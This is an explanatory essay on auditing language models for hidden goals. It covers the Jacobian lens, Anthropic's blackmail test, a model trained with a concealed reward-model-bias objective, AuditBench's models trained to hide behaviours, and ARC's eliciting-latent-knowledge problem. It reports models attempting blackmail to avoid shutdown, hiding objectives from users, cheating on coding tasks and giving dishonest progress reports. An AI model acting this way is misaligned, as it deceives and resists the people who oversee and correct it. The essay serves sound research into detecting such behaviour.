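Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's blackmail test. The list included "leverage" and "blackmail" as the model read about the executive's affair, and "threat" and "survival" when it read that he planned to shut it down. But "fake" and "fictional" had appeared early on, and the model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs.

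The researchers then removed the patterns for more than two dozen words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". Afterward, the model wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most of the others, it still refused on the grounds that blackmail was wrong.

The 180 runs without blackmail are therefore weak evidence of how the model would act if it didn't suspect a test. But a model with some of its patterns removed may not behave exactly like an intact model facing a real threat, so the 7% is only a rough guide.

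The lens also revealed traces of preferences that the model's behaviour didn't show. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began its answer for it, choosing the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. Yet immediately after the choice, "BUT" was far stronger on the internal list than when the researchers had chosen the model's preferred option. This shows that the model registered a conflict with its usual answer, but not how much it would do to get the option it preferred.

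### Finding a goal that researchers put there

Auditors can test their methods on a model whose goal they already know. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic described a model they had trained to believe that reward models, the systems that score answers during training, have certain fixed biases. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model tried to satisfy these biases and to hide that objective from users.

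Marks's team used the model to test groups of auditors, some with access to its internals and others without. They also introduced an indirect way to question such a model, by having it write the user's next message. The model had learned to hide its goal when writing as the Assistant, but it might reveal that goal when writing as the user.

Gurnee and colleagues later examined this model with their lens. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared on any question in a version of the model without the hidden objective. They also examined the model that Monte MacDiarmid's team had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On an ordinary request for code to check credit-card numbers, the lens's list included "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". No such signs appeared on questions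 unrelated to code.

In both cases the researchers knew the answer and counted words related to it. An auditor who didn't know it would have seen "reward" and "bias" among words like "AI", "chat" and "assistant", and might have concluded that the model was trying to avoid bias. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, the lens lists concepts without showing how they fit together. A list containing "operator", "shutdown" and "stop" would fit either a plan to obey the operator or a plan to resist.

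### Fifty-six models with a secret

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an auditor can identify a model's hidden behaviour without knowing it in advance. They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess.

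The auditor was an AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, often with an additional tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus many user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
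| Conversation, plus strengthening an internal "honesty" pattern | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the model. Some that did were useful on easier cases, but two well-known methods of reading internal patterns gave little benefit on any kind of model. (The Jacobian lens came out later.) Tools that had produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately also helped the agent less than expected. The agent sometimes hardly used them, couldn't tell important clues from noise, or drew the wrong conclusion.

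Success also depended on how a model had learned its hidden behaviour. The best tool exposed more than 80% of the models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and hardly at all when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. This is discouraging, because goals that arise in ordinary training probably come from practice more often than from descriptions.

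Real audits would also be harder because an auditor of a new system has to decide whether there is anything to find, whereas the agent knew that every model had something. If the auditor made ten guesses about a model with nothing to find, some would probably sound plausible.

### The diamond in the vault

A more direct approach would be to train a system to translate a model's internal states into plain answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a basic problem with this idea, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond.

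The diamond sits in a vault full of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would like best. But if someone has taken the diamond and tampered with the camera, the video can look just as good as if the diamond were safe.

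If the predictor correctly predicts what a hacked camera will show, its internal states must represent the hacking somewhere. Developers could therefore add a second part, the reporter, which reads those states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They would train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, and hope that its answers would stay truthful in harder cases.

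But training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts into words what the predictor represents about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and says that.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
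| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The training data can include only cases like the first two rows, where people know what happened. Both reporters answer those cases correctly, but the simulator fails in the third row, where people most need an honest answer. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with the first and third rows. Their videos are identical, so the simulator has to give the same answer to both.

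People's labeling mistakes make this worse. If they label 10,000 cases and get 50 wrong, a perfect translator would disagree with 50 of the labels, while a perfect simulator would reproduce every error and score higher.

One remedy that Christiano and colleagues consider is for a trusted person to secretly tamper with the camera and then label the case correctly. This would expose a reporter that answered as an ordinary observer would. But a reporter that reasoned as well as any human could would still pass, and it would fail later if a theft relied on some fact about transistors that no human knew.

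Developers could instead favour the simpler reporter. That may be the translator, which needs only a dictionary, while the simulator needs a whole model of human thinking. But the dictionary could be longer than that model if the predictor's picture of the world is large and strange enough. Developers could also compare answers across many similar cases, because a simulator might report tampering in one and miss it in another nearly identical case. A more capable reporter, though, might learn to keep its false answers consistent.

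These objections show that developers can't tell from good answers on the training cases which reporter they have, but not that a simulator is the likely result. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in a case they can coherently describe, however improbable. They find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate, since the predictor has already inferred what is going on.

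The Jacobian lens avoids part of this problem because it isn't trained on human judgements. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results and ignored them in its reply. Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to look inside the model and found the words "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This is close to what the vault's owner needs, which is a sign that the system has detected a false picture even though it hasn't said so.

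However, the lens finds words that a model is disposed to say, and training can change those. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 on what it would say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its principles. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common on its internal list even when nobody interrupted. Its behaviour also improved. Its score for dishonest progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the new patterns. But developers who trained a model to sound reassuring might change the words inside it without changing its behaviour to match.

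### Goals that have no human name

*ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of this work, describes the core difficulty as mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human one. The two might not divide the world in the same way. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that has no concept of "the diamond's location" but represents what is at every point in space. A translator could still determine whether the diamond was in the vault by checking the points inside the vault.

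The example shows that people can sometimes get answers in their own terms from a system that uses very different ones. They also don't need to understand how a theft works to reject a plan that ends with the diamond gone. Even if no human could grasp a superintelligence's goal, a good translator might still let us find out whether its plan would leave people alive, free and able to switch it off. Likewise, Conitzer's ants could learn that a plan would save their colony even if they didn't understand antifungal drugs.

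This would protect us only from harms we know to ask about. It also wouldn't tell us what the system was trying to achieve, so we couldn't predict its choices in situations we hadn't asked about. And the answers might be very hard to extract. Christiano and colleagues suggest that an AI could forecast the distant future from principles about whole societies that don't refer to what any individual wants or believes. If we then asked whether people would be happy with the outcome, we would be asking about something the AI had never worked out.

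The Jacobian lens has a similar limit, because it can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as two separate words. A concept for which humans have no word might appear as several loosely related words, or not at all. At some points in a text, Gurnee and colleagues can't interpret the lens's top words, and they don't know whether these are noise or something real that they don't recognise.

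Researchers could still learn something about a pattern they couldn't name. If strengthening it made a system resist correction and removing it made the system cooperate, they would know what it did in those tests. That might be enough to justify an alarm that goes off whenever the pattern becomes active, but not to predict what the pattern would do in other situations.

### Could AI explain AI?

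A trusted AI system might do this work for us. It could study a slightly more capable system, explain it to us, and then help us check the next one. Christiano and colleagues discuss proposals of this kind, in which AI assistants handle only tasks that can be split into pieces small enough for a person to check.

AuditBench partially tests the proposal, and the results are not very encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 was probably more capable than the Llama models it investigated, which should have made the task easier. Even with its best tool, it missed the secret in 42% of its attempts. A more capable auditor might do better, but the proposal requires an auditor weaker than its target.

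Errors could also accumulate. If each system in a chain of ten has a 95% chance of explaining the next correctly, and mistakes are independent and never corrected, the chance that all ten explanations are correct is only about 60%. Later checks might catch some mistakes, but systems trained in similar ways could share blind spots, which would make the checks less useful.

Christiano and colleagues object that, even if assistants are perfectly honest, training a system to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one to explain it. A future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might be much easier to build than a system that could explain why each protein folds as it does. If so, explanations would always arrive after the systems they were meant to explain, unless developers were willing to wait for the explanations and fund them.

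The assistants also have to be honest, which brings back the problem of the two reporters. If people reward explanations they find convincing, an assistant may learn to produce convincing explanations whether or not they are true. One way around this is to have one network describe a model's internal state in words and another rebuild the state from the description alone, so that the description has to contain real information. Even so, Gurnee and colleagues warn that free-text methods risk producing claims with no basis in the model's state.

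People could also judge an explanation by what it predicts. An assistant might say that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to blackmail the executive partly because it suspected it was being tested. If so, it should refuse less often without that suspicion. Researchers could remove the suspicion and count the refusals, without following the rest of the assistant's reasoning. This check would work even if the assistant were much better than people at interpretability, but only for behaviour that researchers could safely bring about and would recognise.
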